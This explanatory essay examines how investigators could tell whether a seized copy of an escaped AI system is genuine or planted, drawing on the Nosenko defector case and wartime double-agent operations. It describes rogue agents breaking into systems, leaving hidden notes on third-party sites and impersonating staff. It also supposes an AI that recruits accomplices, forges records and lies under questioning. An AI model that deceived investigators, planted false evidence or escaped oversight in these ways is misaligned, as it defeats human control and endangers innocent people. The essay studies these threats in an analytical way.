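# Is a Seized AI Copy Genuine or a Plant? Establishing Its Bona Fides

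## What is a seized AI copy, and what must investigators establish about it?

A seized AI copy is a captured version of an AI system, together with any software and stored records that came with it. Investigators would want to question it because, like a defector, it may hold the names of accomplices and the outline of a plan. But it may also be a trap, so before anyone acts on what it discloses, investigators must establish its *bona fides*. Intelligence officers use this term to mean that a source is what it claims to be and is not working for the other side.

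Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's control and recruited people to help it. Police raid a rented office and seize a server that holds a copy of the model and notes listing twenty people as recruits, with dates of contact and sums paid. The system is still running on other machines that the police cannot reach. If the list is true, the police can arrest twenty accomplices, but if the system planted the server, they may arrest twenty innocent people, some of whom could be the engineers most likely to track the system down.

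The case is hypothetical. Nobody has publicly reported an AI system planting a copy of itself, and the full escape that would precede it has yet to happen. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of a test environment, but classes full escape as hypothetical. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, fell well short of escape. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, those agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. Most claims about seized copies are therefore inferences, drawn partly from human spy cases and partly from experiments on language models.

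### The parts of an AI system, and where the names sit

A seized AI copy has several parts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides an AI agent into components that investigators have to examine separately. The central component is the model, whose weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the scaffolding supplies each time. Logs record the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes before it acts. Many agents also have a memory store of notes, messages and files that the system keeps outside the weights and reads back while working.

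These parts can be on different machines. A commenter on *but have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong post demanding proof that no copy of OpenAI's model was running elsewhere, describes the usual arrangement, in which one computer runs the model, another tracks the agent's state, and a third executes the agent's code. Another commenter says the scaffolding could leave without the weights if it includes stolen credentials for using the model remotely. So a seized server could easily hold a memory store but no weights.

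Something close to a partial seizure has already happened, though with an agent that criminals built. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the security firm Symantec set up a decoy server, and an attacking agent handed over its entire set of instructions. The agent ran on hijacked AI models that belonged to other people, so Symantec could learn a great deal about its orders without capturing a model. The police in the invented case, by contrast, have both the weights and the notes.

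The twenty names, however, would almost certainly be in the notes. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, and when training stops, the weights stop changing. The model then learns of later events only through text that the scaffolding gives it. For example, in *Anthropic vs. the U.S. Government*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, a contributor complains that Anthropic's model Opus did not know about Google's Nano Banana, which was released in August 2025. The remedy was to write documentation into files and give those to the model. Similarly, if a system recruits someone after its training ends, it has to save the name somewhere, or the next session will start without it.

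OpenAI's agents relied on outside records in this way. Separate runs that were supposed to be isolated from one another passed on facts by leaving notes in a shared software repository, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that researchers found agents had used at least twelve more websites as message boards. So a memory store may be spread across third-party sites, and a single server may hold only part of it.

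If somebody continued to train the model on its own records, some of the names could end up in the weights. Ordinarily, though, the list is a text file, and anyone with permission to write to that file can change it. If the police start the copy, ask it who its recruits are, and get the same twenty names, the copy has most likely just read the file, so its answer cannot count as independent evidence that the list is accurate.

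### Terms from intelligence work

Intelligence services have long dealt with doubtful sources, and their vocabulary is useful here. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines a defector as a person of intelligence value who volunteers to work for a foreign service in exchange for asylum. In *Observations on the Double Agent*, an article written for CIA officers that became public in 1994, Begoum uses "walk-in" to mean somebody who turns up, or makes contact by letter, telephone or radio, to say that he works for a hostile service and is willing to turn against it. A dangle is somebody a service places within the other side's reach so that the other side will recruit him. A cover story is a false explanation of who somebody is or what he is doing.

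Dangles are well documented. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes how the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent Aleksandr Zhomov to the CIA as a dangle, as part of a disinformation campaign to protect Aldrich Ames, its source inside the CIA. Telling a dangle from a defector can be very hard even with the man in custody. CIA officers reached opposite conclusions about the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko while the agency was holding him.

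A planted server is closer to what Begoum calls passive provocation, or a "stake-out", than to a walk-in, because it makes no approach. In a stake-out, an intelligence service works out which people its opponent would like to recruit, recruits them first, and then waits. In the AI version, the system would work out what kind of server the police hope to find. The cover story would explain the server's presence, for example through an unpaid hosting bill suggesting that a careless recruit forgot to wipe the server.

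Accurate information does not prove that the copy is genuine either. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* defines "chicken feed" as genuine but not seriously damaging intelligence that a service hands over to make its agent believable. According to Begoum, the Soviets went further and sacrificed valuable information for an important double agent. Even if the police checked five of the twenty names and found that all five were real recruits, the copy could still be a plant.

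### Four separate questions

Asking whether the copy is "real" runs together four questions, and a copy can do well on one while failing another.

The police need to know whether the copy is current, meaning that it reflects the live system's recent state rather than its state from months ago. A copy whose notes run up to the night before the raid looks current, but it may not match the live system, meaning that the two do not share the same weights, scaffolding and instructions. For example, the live system might have moved to a newer model in the spring and kept the old one for minor tasks, still giving it new notes. The police could then learn a good deal about recent events from the copy but use it to make poor predictions about what the live system will do next.

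Labels in the records are weak evidence of a match. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents "self-identifying as from OpenAI", but somebody has to check an agent's description of itself. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents in another company's test had impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI had opened an "agent hotline" through which the agents could write to humans. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* counts 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as employees, engineers or auditors. Epoch AI did not independently verify which models had taken part.

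A better basis for comparison is a reference copy, a version of the same model from a trusted source such as its developer. It must be the right version, so Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to state the exact model and system version. Even a developer can overlook a saved version of its own model. OpenAI reported that the family of models behind the July incident had been shut down and the weights locked down by 23 July, then found another saved version still in light use on 29 July.

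A seized copy can match the live system's weights, scaffolding and instructions exactly and still have been altered. For example, somebody may have replaced six of the twenty names in its notes the day before the raid. Somebody may also have changed the weights, in which case the copy would no longer match, but the police may be unable to tell without access to the live system.

Finally, suppose that nobody has altered the copy since it was in ordinary use. When the police ask it to explain the list, it tells them that the twenty people are customers and that the real recruits are other people. It is lying, because it has the same goals as the live system and a truthful answer would work against them.

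An honest copy can also mislead investigators. If somebody has rewritten the notes, a copy that reports them faithfully will pass any test for lying while sending the police after the wrong people. Such a copy is an unwitting plant, which sincerely treats as true a falsehood somebody has supplied. Begoum considered the unwitting double agent "an extremely rare bird", because it takes great skill to deceive a person about which side he is serving. Changing a line in a text file takes hardly any skill, so unwitting plants would likely be among the main worries with seized AI copies.

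### Innocent explanations for a wrong list

Errors in the list have at least three possible explanations besides a plant. The server may hold an old backup, with a list that was correct when the system wrote it but omits recent recruits and includes people who have since dropped out. A disk fault or an interrupted save may have corrupted the memory store, cutting off the file or joining one person's name to another's address. Or the model may have made up the names instead of taking them from the notes, since language models sometimes fill gaps with plausible inventions. In that case, the names will not be in the store and may well change when the police ask again.

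Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* argues that, in the July hacking incident, capability is not the same as intent, and that poor containment can explain behaviour that looks like a choice to escape. The same caution applies to a false name, which shows that something went wrong but, on its own, gives little indication of whether anybody intended it.

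These alternatives change how much the evidence is worth. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the copy is a plant than if it is genuine. Take some invented figures. Say that a planted list would contain several wrong names 80% of the time, and a genuine list in good condition only 5% of the time. Finding several wrong names then gives a ratio of 16, which looks like strong evidence of a plant. But suppose that half of all genuine copies come with stale or damaged notes, and that half of those contain several wrong names. The probability for genuine copies overall becomes

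(0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.275

and the ratio drops to 0.8 ÷ 0.275, or just under 3. The police have found exactly the same errors in both calculations. In the first they forgot about backups and bad disks.

The pattern of the errors should help more than their number. Disk faults cause errors regardless of who is affected, whereas a planted list would tend to hurt or shield particular people. But a capable system could anticipate this and make its false list look like an old backup by including a few stale entries.

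### How a copy differs from a human defector

In several respects the police are better off than any Cold War interrogator. Begoum advises officers to get enough information for a polygraph test and file checks within one or two meetings, and to act on it very quickly, because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man". The police, however, can reset a copy to its starting state after every conversation. They can reveal what they already know to one duplicate, watch how it reacts, delete it, and put the same question to another that has heard nothing. They can ask a question thousands of times in different wordings. If the police have the weights, specialists can also examine the model's internal activity while it answers, which has no real equivalent in a human interrogation.

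Investigators can also control a copy more easily than a human agent. Begoum notes that complete physical control over a double agent is rare in peacetime, and that some captured wartime agents still managed to signal to their own side that they were under duress. Such a signal is much harder to send from a machine with no network connection. A reset may not be enough to re-run an incident, though. Ezell and colleagues explain that this can require the same model version, software environment and settings, such as the random seed, a number that determines the chance element in a model's output.

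However, people can edit a copy. Ezell and colleagues list targeted edits among the ways developers adjust a model, and they cite research in which some edits damaged performance on unrelated tests. An edit may therefore leave traces, but investigators can't count on finding them. Questioning duplicates of the copy doesn't help, because they all inherit the same edit, so even a thousand matching answers amount to evidence from one source.

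Investigators can also check a defector's past against sources other than his own account. Begoum thought the most important clue to an agent's future conduct was his original allegiance, including its length and strength, and an investigator can look for people who knew him at the time. Much of a seized copy's past, however, consists of files that arrived on the same server. A reference copy can show what the model was like when it left its developer, but not whom the system interacted with afterwards.

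Some of these questions have already come up in practice. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, a forum post titled *Should OpenAI's rogue agent be punished?* argued that people should interview and cross-examine the agent, in public or in court, and that the law should require companies to keep the weights and transcripts for that purpose. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue asked OpenAI that same month to release the records of what its agents had done.

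One reader who replied to the forum post doubted that a model has access to anything like the truth about its past intentions, even if it is willing to tell it. Another answered that if OpenAI had kept the weights and the full text of the agent's inputs and outputs, OpenAI could restart the agent from any point and ask what it intended at that moment. A third saw little use in interviewing the agent because its goals already seemed obvious.

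The restart idea suits a developer that kept its own records. But the police in the invented case would restart the copy from logs found on the seized server, and whoever prepared the server could also have written those logs.

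## How did the CIA reach opposite verdicts on Yuri Nosenko?

Yuri Nosenko was a middle-ranking KGB officer who offered secrets to the CIA in 1962 and defected to the United States in 1964. The CIA first took him for a genuine source, then decided the KGB had sent him and locked him up for years, and finally cleared him and hired him as a consultant. CIA officers wrote six major studies of the case between 1967 and 1981, and some of the people involved never accepted the outcome. The evidence changed much less than the verdicts did, so the case shows how an investigator's method affects his conclusions about a doubtful source.

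The two most detailed accounts come from CIA insiders. CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976) is the report of a small team under John Hart, a retired officer whom the agency recalled to investigate how it had handled Nosenko. In *Nosenko*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Heuer (1987) compared the arguments on both sides. Richards Heuer followed the case from 1965 to 1969 without working on it, and he later ran a CIA unit that applied social science to intelligence, according to CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. Both men made their careers at the CIA and sided with Nosenko, which may have affected how they described his accusers.

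### From genuine to planted in a few weeks

Nosenko approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He was the security officer of a Soviet disarmament delegation, responsible for watching the other delegates, none of whom could watch him. According to Hart's CIA report, he said that a Swiss woman had stolen 900 francs of official money from him and that he had to replace it to save his career. For 2,000 francs he offered two secrets, both of which turned out to be true. One was that the KGB had recruited an American sergeant at the US embassy in Moscow. The other was that a Soviet official whom the CIA thought it had recruited was really working for the KGB.

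Two days after first contact, the officers who met Nosenko cabled Washington that he had "conclusively proved" his bona fides. CIA's *The Bona Fides of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* gives the same verdict after five meetings. Tennent Bagley, the principal case officer, flew home with the tapes, believing he had the biggest case of his career.

In Washington, Bagley met James Angleton, who had built up the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff and ran it more or less as he liked. Angleton gave him ten to fifteen volumes of interviews with another KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, who had defected six months earlier. Bagley read them over a weekend and changed his mind. He now thought the KGB had sent Nosenko.

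Golitsyn had been telling the CIA that the KGB was running an enormous disinformation programme against the West and would probably try to discredit him. Early in 1962 he had been diagnosed with a "paranoid personality". Hart's team found that the CIA had worried that this might lead Golitsyn to break off the interviews, but had not asked whether it affected the value of his theories. The agency could check his facts about particular agents, but it also came to depend on his generalisations, which were much harder to check.

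Bagley and Angleton then wanted Golitsyn's opinion of the new source. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's secret operations, would not let them name Nosenko, so they made up an anonymous letter from a KGB man and put some of Nosenko's information in it. According to Hart's account for the CIA, Bagley told Golitsyn he thought the letter might well be the start of a disinformation operation, and Golitsyn agreed. His agreement was very weak evidence, because Bagley had taken the suspicion from Golitsyn's own interviews before suggesting it to him.

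Golitsyn also made a loose prediction. When Bagley pointed out that the source had done nothing to discredit him, Golitsyn suggested that the KGB might want to kidnap him or draw investigators away from his leads, or might have other aims. He thought the KGB might use the first meetings to build trust and do the real damage at the next ones.

### Defection and confinement

Nosenko returned to Geneva for the next meetings in January 1964. He surprised the CIA by asking to defect at once and by saying he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, the former US Marine who had lived in the Soviet Union and had assassinated President Kennedy two months before. Nosenko said the KGB had had nothing to do with Oswald or the killing. Heuer explains that parts of this account did not fit what the CIA believed about normal KGB practice. The CIA wanted Nosenko whether or not he was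 genuine, because a genuine defector would be a witness on the most urgent question in Washington, and a plant would mean the KGB was hiding something about Oswald.

So the agency pretended to believe him. On 27 January, David Murphy, the head of the CIA's Soviet division, wrote to Helms that the goal must be to "break" Nosenko and learn his mission. Three days later Bagley told Nosenko that Helms was enthusiastic about him. By mid-February Nosenko was in a comfortable safehouse near Washington, and his main handler already had orders to regard him as a KGB man.

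Officers in this frame of mind could find a sinister meaning in almost anything. At a meeting in Geneva, for example, an officer went behind the apartment's bar to pour drinks, and Nosenko smiled and said, "You are the barman." The CIA had once used the codename AEBARMAN for Nosenko, and the officer feared that he knew it and that the KGB must have a source inside the CIA. Murphy sent the story on to Helms. FBI officers who worked on the case, meanwhile, thought Nosenko was a real defector.

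In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko a polygraph test, which records reactions such as pulse and breathing during questioning. The Soviet division had told the examiner to accuse Nosenko of lying whatever the result. The examiner also attached an extra device, supposedly for reading brain waves, to make Nosenko more anxious. The examiner concluded that Nosenko was "a dispatched agent". A senior CIA specialist who reviewed the charts in 1966 called this a gross misinterpretation and found that the examiner had scored some answers as lies although the CIA knew they were true. According to Hart's CIA report, the two main papers against Nosenko still cited the test, without disclosing how the CIA had conducted it.

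The polygraph test was of little use because it also began a hostile interrogation. An innocent man may well react strongly to being wired to a strange machine and then called a liar. Investigators could similarly spoil their results by telling a seized copy that they know it is a plant and then treating its confused answers as proof.

After the test, the CIA confined Nosenko with the Attorney General's approval. At the end of 1964 it moved him to a specially built unit at Camp Peary, a CIA training base in Virginia. Heuer says Nosenko's interrogators used psychological intimidation and physical hardship but never physically abused him. They wanted him to admit that he did not know things he should have known, which would show that he had never held the posts he claimed. They took little interest in what he could tell them about the KGB.

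Murphy's plans for ending the case left even less room for the possibility that Nosenko was genuine. In March 1964, weeks before the interrogation started, Murphy proposed telling the press that Nosenko had confessed, which he never did, and then putting him on a train into East Berlin.

### How the CIA changed its mind

In August 1966 Helms, by then Director of the CIA, gave the Soviet division sixty days to finish its case. The division took about six months. In February 1967 Bagley delivered an 835-page report that listed hundreds of gaps and contradictions in Nosenko's story, and colleagues called it the "Thousand Pager". The Counterintelligence Staff agreed with the report's verdict but disputed part of the reasoning, and Bagley cut the report to 407 pages. The shorter version, the second of the six studies, came out in February 1968 but had no effect because Helms had already given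 the case to other people.

One of them was Gordon Stewart, a senior officer who reviewed the long report. He thought it read like a prosecutor's brief, in which every discrepancy counted as evidence of guilt. He accepted that the Soviet division had shown many of Nosenko's statements to be plainly false. But a man may say false things out of vanity or forgetfulness, and Stewart concluded that the division had not shown that the KGB controlled Nosenko.

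In October 1967 Bruce Solie, of the CIA's Office of Security, began questioning Nosenko again. Over nine months of friendly questioning, he let Nosenko put together a single coherent account instead of setting traps for him. Nosenko passed a new polygraph in August 1968, and in October Solie reported that Nosenko was a genuine defector.

The new leaders of the Soviet division then asked three of their own officers to review the case. The three came from different backgrounds and held different views, and they agreed that if any one of them thought an anomaly was important, the other two had to deal with it. They quickly dismissed most of Bagley's list, leaving 14 anomalies. In January 1969 they voted two to one that Nosenko was genuine. According to Heuer, one of the two officers in the majority had started out believing that the KGB had sent Nosenko, and the officer who still voted against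 him had become much less confident.

The CIA put Nosenko on its payroll in March 1969. Helms still had doubts, but he gave Solie a medal for his work on the case. Helms had given Bagley one about four years earlier for exposing Nosenko as a plant.

Hart's report followed in 1976. His team documented bad transcripts, wrong assumptions about the KGB and a set of preconceptions that no Soviet source could have satisfied. Heuer agreed with the verdict but faulted Hart for not really answering the argument that the KGB had sent Nosenko. Hart thought the accusers had discredited themselves so thoroughly that he did not need to answer it. The detailed answer came only in 1981, after Bagley sent the new CIA director, William Casey, a paper called "Why Nosenko Is a Plant and Why It Matters". Casey asked Jack Fieldhouse to check it, and Fieldhouse rejected Bagley's points one by one. Fieldhouse also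 asked how so many capable officers could have been wrong for so long. Part of his answer was that fear of the KGB had been close to its height before Nosenko appeared.

### Heuer's five ways of judging deception

Heuer noticed that the two sides were often arguing about different things. He identified five ways of deciding whether a source is part of a deception, and argued that the one an officer chose determined which evidence he looked at and possibly what he concluded. That choice depended a good deal on where the officer worked and what he had done before.

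An investigator can ask what the opponent would gain by deceiving him. Bagley did this in 1962. Golitsyn had given the CIA leads to KGB agents. The KGB wanted to protect those agents, and now a second KGB officer was talking about some of the same cases. That was a fair reason to look harder at Nosenko, but the KGB nearly always had some reason to deceive the CIA, whether or not a particular defector was genuine.

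The KGB's supposed motive also kept changing. At various times the CIA suspected that the KGB wanted to divert it from Golitsyn's leads, kidnap Golitsyn, conceal something about Oswald, track down other defectors, or make defection itself look bad. An accuser who can replace each failed motive with another will always have one to offer. An AI system on the run would likewise almost always have something to gain from misleading the police, so its motive would be weak evidence that any particular server was a plant.

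An investigator can look for **anomalies**, meaning contradictions, gaps in what the source should know, or behaviour out of line with how his service normally works. Bagley's long report relied mainly on this method. It is reasonable, since a person reciting a prepared story will often slip up on details he never lived through. It did catch Nosenko in lies, but it does not show why somebody lied, and the investigator may be wrong about what is normal.

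Nosenko's story about a recall cable was consistent with both verdicts. In February 1964, Bagley was pressing him to stay in Geneva long enough to help the CIA bug the local KGB office. Nosenko then said that Moscow had cabled him to come home, and the CIA had to get him out straight away. He later admitted that he had made up the cable. His accusers could say that the KGB had scripted the lie to hurry the CIA into accepting him. But a genuine defector who badly wanted to leave, and whose CIA handlers kept asking him to wait, had the same reason to invent it.

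Other anomalies originated with the CIA. One came from a mistranslation of the word "mechanic", so Nosenko was being blamed for an error in the record of his own words. Angleton also thought it odd that an officer of the KGB directorate responsible for security inside the Soviet Union was at a conference in Switzerland, but Nosenko was there to watch Soviet citizens, a natural job for someone from that directorate.

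In March 1964 the Soviet division claimed that Nosenko had given almost no "positive intelligence", meaning information about Soviet plans and capabilities rather than Soviet spies, and treated this as grounds for doubting him. A later CIA memorandum said that the claim was incorrect, that only three people in the clandestine service had the experience to judge, and that nobody had consulted them.

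These answers show that the anomalies were weaker evidence against Nosenko than they seemed, though they don't prove that he was genuine. A real defector who drank heavily, exaggerated, and was questioned by people who had poor transcripts could easily have produced most of the anomalies.

In a **litmus test**, the investigator compares a doubtful source with one he already trusts, and becomes suspicious where the two disagree. Angleton's trusted source was Golitsyn. Much of what Nosenko said conflicted with Golitsyn's account, so Nosenko failed this test.

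The CIA judged Nosenko against Golitsyn's information, so its verdict could be no more reliable than that information, which it had not examined very carefully. Hart's CIA report found that the Counterintelligence Staff had no Russian linguist who could work on either case. The staff questioned Golitsyn in English, which he did not speak fluently, and relied on translations of Nosenko. Angleton also controlled who could see Golitsyn's information. Murphy, who was responsible for operations against the Soviet Union, met Golitsyn only once and saw little of the raw material, so the officers using Golitsyn's information to condemn Nosenko were mostly unable to check it.

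Litmus tests can work very well when the standard is sound. A reference copy of a seized AI model could serve as that standard if investigators had a reason to believe it was clean other than that it came first.

**Cost accounting.** Under this method, a source is probably genuine if he has given away more than any deception could be worth to the other side. FBI officers tended to reason this way, and so did Solie, whose favourable verdict rested mainly on the value of what Nosenko had provided.

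By Heuer's figures, Nosenko gave leads to about 238 Americans who had interested the KGB. His information helped the United States find 52 microphones in its Moscow embassy, 47 of them active. He also helped identify William Vassall, a KGB agent in the British Admiralty.

These totals overstate the KGB's losses, though. It loses little when the CIA learns the name of an American tourist the KGB once thought of approaching, and very little when it gives up an agent whom its enemy is about to catch anyway. The Soviet division argued that Vassall was such an agent. Golitsyn had already given a vaguer lead to him, so the division reasoned that the British would have found him sooner or later, and the KGB could give him up with little loss to make Nosenko look good. Bagley made a similar point about the microphones, since Golitsyn had warned of those too.

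Only the damage Nosenko did beyond what Golitsyn had already done therefore matters. The microphones still look like a real loss, since a general warning that an embassy is bugged is less useful than information that helps people find the bugs. Vassall is a weaker case. Weighing the losses worked better than the other methods here, but only if the person doing it knew what the KGB thought it had already lost and how much it was willing to give up.

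The accusers had a serious argument on that last point. Bagley and Murphy had both served in the CIA division that dealt with Heinz Felfe, a KGB agent who rose high in West German counterintelligence. Many of their colleagues believed that the KGB had helped his career by letting him expose some of its own valuable operations. Hart's team thought this theory had some merit. If the KGB had sacrificed that much for Felfe, it might also give up a good deal for Nosenko.

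**Predictive test.** An investigator can work out what he should expect to see if the source is a plant, and then check for it. This is the most demanding of the five tests because he has to commit in advance to a prediction that could turn out false. The officers in the Nosenko case mostly avoided it. Golitsyn forecast that the KGB would do damage at later meetings, but his forecast covered kidnapping, disinformation, protecting agents and "other aims", so almost anything Nosenko did next would have matched it.

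The accusers could test one of their claims, that the KGB had an agent high up in the CIA. They searched for him for years and never found him. A well-placed agent might have escaped notice, but the failed search should still have made them less sure of the theory. Instead they extended the search to more senior people.

### Why nobody could disprove the master plot

By the mid-1960s the suspicion of Nosenko had grown into a general theory, which its supporters called the master plot and its critics the monster plot. The theory held that the KGB had a source near the top of the CIA, knew about or even controlled all the agency's Soviet operations, and was using Nosenko and other false sources to keep American investigators busy and protect its real agents. An FBI memorandum quotes an estimate that the plot involved at least three defectors and, at one time or another, more than eight Soviet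 officials whom American intelligence believed it had recruited.

The theory grew this way because officers judged other Soviet sources by what they said about Nosenko. If a new source said something that supported him, they concluded that the KGB had sent that source too, so the source's testimony could not help clear Nosenko. Sources who accused Nosenko remained credible.

Confirming evidence also counted against individuals. Nosenko suggested two old friends the CIA might recruit. One was Vladimir Suslov, a senior Soviet official at the United Nations. In July 1964 the Soviet division noted that other sources had also drawn attention to Suslov, which it took as support for its suspicion that the KGB was offering him to the CIA. A CIA agent had recently mentioned the other man, and the division wondered whether the agent had done so to test its interest. In a chapter of the CIA report on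 the damage to other operations, Hart's team observed that the confirming evidence counted most heavily against the two men.

Treating both confirmation and a lack of confirmation as signs of deception is a mistake even if Nosenko was a plant. If other sources are more likely to confirm a plant's information than a genuine defector's, then confirmation counts against him, but a lack of confirmation is more likely with a genuine defector and must count in his favour. Investigators can count either outcome against him if they have evidence that it is more likely with a plant.

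The interrogation had the same fault. A confession would have shown that Nosenko was a plant. But Murphy wrote beforehand that he did not expect Nosenko ever to cooperate fully, so the lack of a confession did not force anyone in the division to reconsider.

Eventually the suspicion reached the people who had spread it. According to Heuer, some of those involved suspected, at various times, the head and deputy head of the Soviet division, the head of the Counterintelligence Staff and the Director of the CIA. The search for the KGB's agent also permanently damaged the careers of several innocent officers, often because they had Slavic backgrounds or had worked the most with Soviets. Recruitment of real Soviet sources suffered because officers feared the KGB would hear about any success.

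Investigators of a seized copy should probably worry about this part of the case most. If the police decide that a copy is a plant, they might start to distrust any person or record that supports what it told them. They may be right about the copy, but they will have dismissed the evidence that could have shown they were wrong.

### Bagley's reply

Almost forty years after the CIA cleared Nosenko, Bagley still argued in *Spy Wars* (2007) that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect its sources. His case was stronger than the label "monster plot" suggests.

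One reason to doubt Nosenko was that he really had lied. Besides inventing the recall cable, he had claimed to be a lieutenant colonel when he was only a captain, and Bagley thought he didn't know things that a man in his posts could not have missed. The usual reply is that Nosenko was a spoiled and unreliable officer who inflated his own importance. His father had been a Soviet minister, and Hart's team thought that family connections had kept him in the KGB through a string of scandals, including one in which he used false KGB papers at a clinic to hide a venereal infection. A man with that record might well have neglected his work and so not known what his jobs should have taught him. But this explanation is rather convenient, because it can excuse almost any gap in his story.

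Bagley's other main argument concerned the overlap between Nosenko's information and Golitsyn's. Golitsyn had told the CIA that a senior KGB officer, Vladislav Kovshuk, travelled to Washington in 1957 to meet an agent. Nosenko said the agent was the American sergeant he had mentioned in Geneva. Bagley did not believe the KGB would send such an important officer, for so long, to see a sergeant who no longer had much to offer. He suspected that Nosenko was steering the CIA away from somebody more valuable. Nosenko's explanation is odd, and diverting attention from a valuable agent is the kind of task a planted source would be given. But Bagley was relying on his own sense of what the KGB would think worth an officer's time, and mistaken assumptions of that sort had already produced several of the anomalies.

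After the Cold War, Bagley interviewed former KGB officers and said that their accounts supported him. But Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, described Nosenko as a real defector who had seriously harmed the KGB, and the archivist Vasili Mitrokhin's notes from KGB files also treat him as a traitor. Bagley replied that only a handful of people would have known about such an operation, so most officers and files would describe Nosenko as a traitor even if he were a plant. That may be true of a well-run deception, but by this reasoning no evidence from ordinary KGB officers or files could count against Bagley's case, though it could still support it.

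John Newman, a former US Army intelligence officer, went further in *Uncovering Popov's Mole* (2022), arguing that Solie, who cleared Nosenko, was a KGB agent inside the CIA. His case is circumstantial, and it follows the old pattern of treating support for Nosenko as a reason for suspicion. But the possibility is not absurd in principle, because a service with an agent inside the CIA would want him to check its plants. It therefore makes sense to have more than one person do the checking.

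On balance, the evidence favours Nosenko. He gave up information whose loss damaged the KGB, two of the three officers who reviewed the strongest anomalies decided in his favour, and the rival theory survived largely because its supporters discounted the evidence against it. This is not proof, and Stewart may have been right in 1967 that there would never be any.

### The opposite mistake

Clearing Nosenko also had a downside. The CIA did later have a traitor in its ranks, Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to the KGB from 1985. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994, by which time his information had led to the deaths of several of the CIA's Soviet sources.

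An introductory note to a later reprint of Heuer's article praises it but says that Nosenko's exoneration helped to discredit Angleton for good and contributed to years of reluctance to suspect even Ames. This is plausible, though the note gives no evidence for it and there were other reasons why the CIA was slow to catch Ames. Officers who had watched a hunt for traitors ruin innocent colleagues would not have been eager to begin another, and anyone who suggested that the KGB was deceiving the agency risked sounding like Angleton.

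Angleton's general idea was also reasonable. The KGB did use a dangle, Zhomov, to protect Ames, much as Angleton thought it had used Nosenko to protect somebody else. The CIA's mistake in the 1960s was to be certain about one man on weak evidence, which doesn't mean that such operations never happen.

The agency faced the problem again with Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who defected in Rome in August 1985. His information exposed Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, and Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee, both of whom had sold secrets to Moscow. Three months later he walked out of a Washington restaurant, went to the Soviet embassy and claimed that the CIA had drugged and kidnapped him.

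Some people concluded that the KGB had sent Yurchenko, perhaps to draw attention away from Ames, who was one of the CIA officers questioning him. They argued that Howard and Pelton had both left their jobs and were no longer much use to Moscow, so the KGB could give them up. The CIA decided that Yurchenko was a real defector who had changed his mind. He was unhappy in America, his story had leaked to the press, and a woman he had hoped to be with had turned him down. His return to Moscow fits either explanation, so it does little to show which is right. Nosenko stayed in the United States until he died in 2008.

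## Why would an AI system plant a copy, and what would it give up?

An AI system would have a reason to plant a copy of itself if it gained more by misleading investigators than it lost by giving away secrets. Intelligence services face the same trade-off when they plant a false source. They have to supply enough true information to make the source believable, and the other side can use that information against them. Several well-documented operations give some idea of how much a service has to give away. The claims below about an AI system's own reasons are inferences.

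### What services have paid for their plants

Britain's Double-Cross System of the Second World War is probably the best documented case. MI5, the domestic security service, caught German spies in Britain and used many of them to send reports that it controlled back to Germany. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes how this worked. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don who had spent four and a half years on the operation, wrote it in 1945 as a secret report for MI5.

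A new double agent was a liability because he had to send accurate reports for months, often years, before the Germans would trust him enough to believe an important lie. If they asked an agent with some training in aeronautics about a particular aircraft, he could hardly claim to know nothing, so somebody had to decide how much of the truth he could tell. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee met every week to make these decisions. Masterman thought the sacrifice was usually modest, because many agents won German trust without giving away anything especially secret. It grew with the importance of the agent and of the lie he was meant to tell.

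The British used the trust they had built to protect the Normandy landings of June 1944. Their agents had been reporting on army units in England, some real and some invented. When the real units arrived in France, the Germans questioned prisoners and found the reports on those units accurate, which made the invented units more believable. Three days after the landings, an agent codenamed Garbo reported that the Allies had 75 divisions, when they had about 50, and that the main attack was still to come near Calais. About seven German divisions that could have joined the fighting stayed near Calais for another two weeks. Masterman had an interest in crediting his own agents, and fake radio traffic also supported the story, but the Germans clearly believed it.

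The United States did something similar in operation SHOCKER. In 1959 the FBI sent an army sergeant, Joe Cassidy, to play volleyball once a week at a Washington YMCA where a Soviet military intelligence officer also played. The officer approached him after six months. David Wise, who wrote a book about the case, told C-SPAN that Cassidy then passed secret documents, many of them genuine, to the Soviet Union for 21 years. Wise said the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, had approved every document.

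The main lie concerned nerve gas. In the 1960s Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal, where the US Army developed chemical weapons, and he gave the Soviets the formula for a gas called GJ. The gas was real and deadly, but American scientists had found it too unstable to use in a weapon, and they hoped Moscow would waste time and money on it. Penguin Random House's summary of Wise's book *Cassidy's Run* raises the possibility that the deception spurred Moscow to develop the world's most powerful nerve gas. This is speculative, since Soviet chemists had other reasons to work on nerve gas. Still, a sponsor can't be sure what its opponent will do with a true secret.

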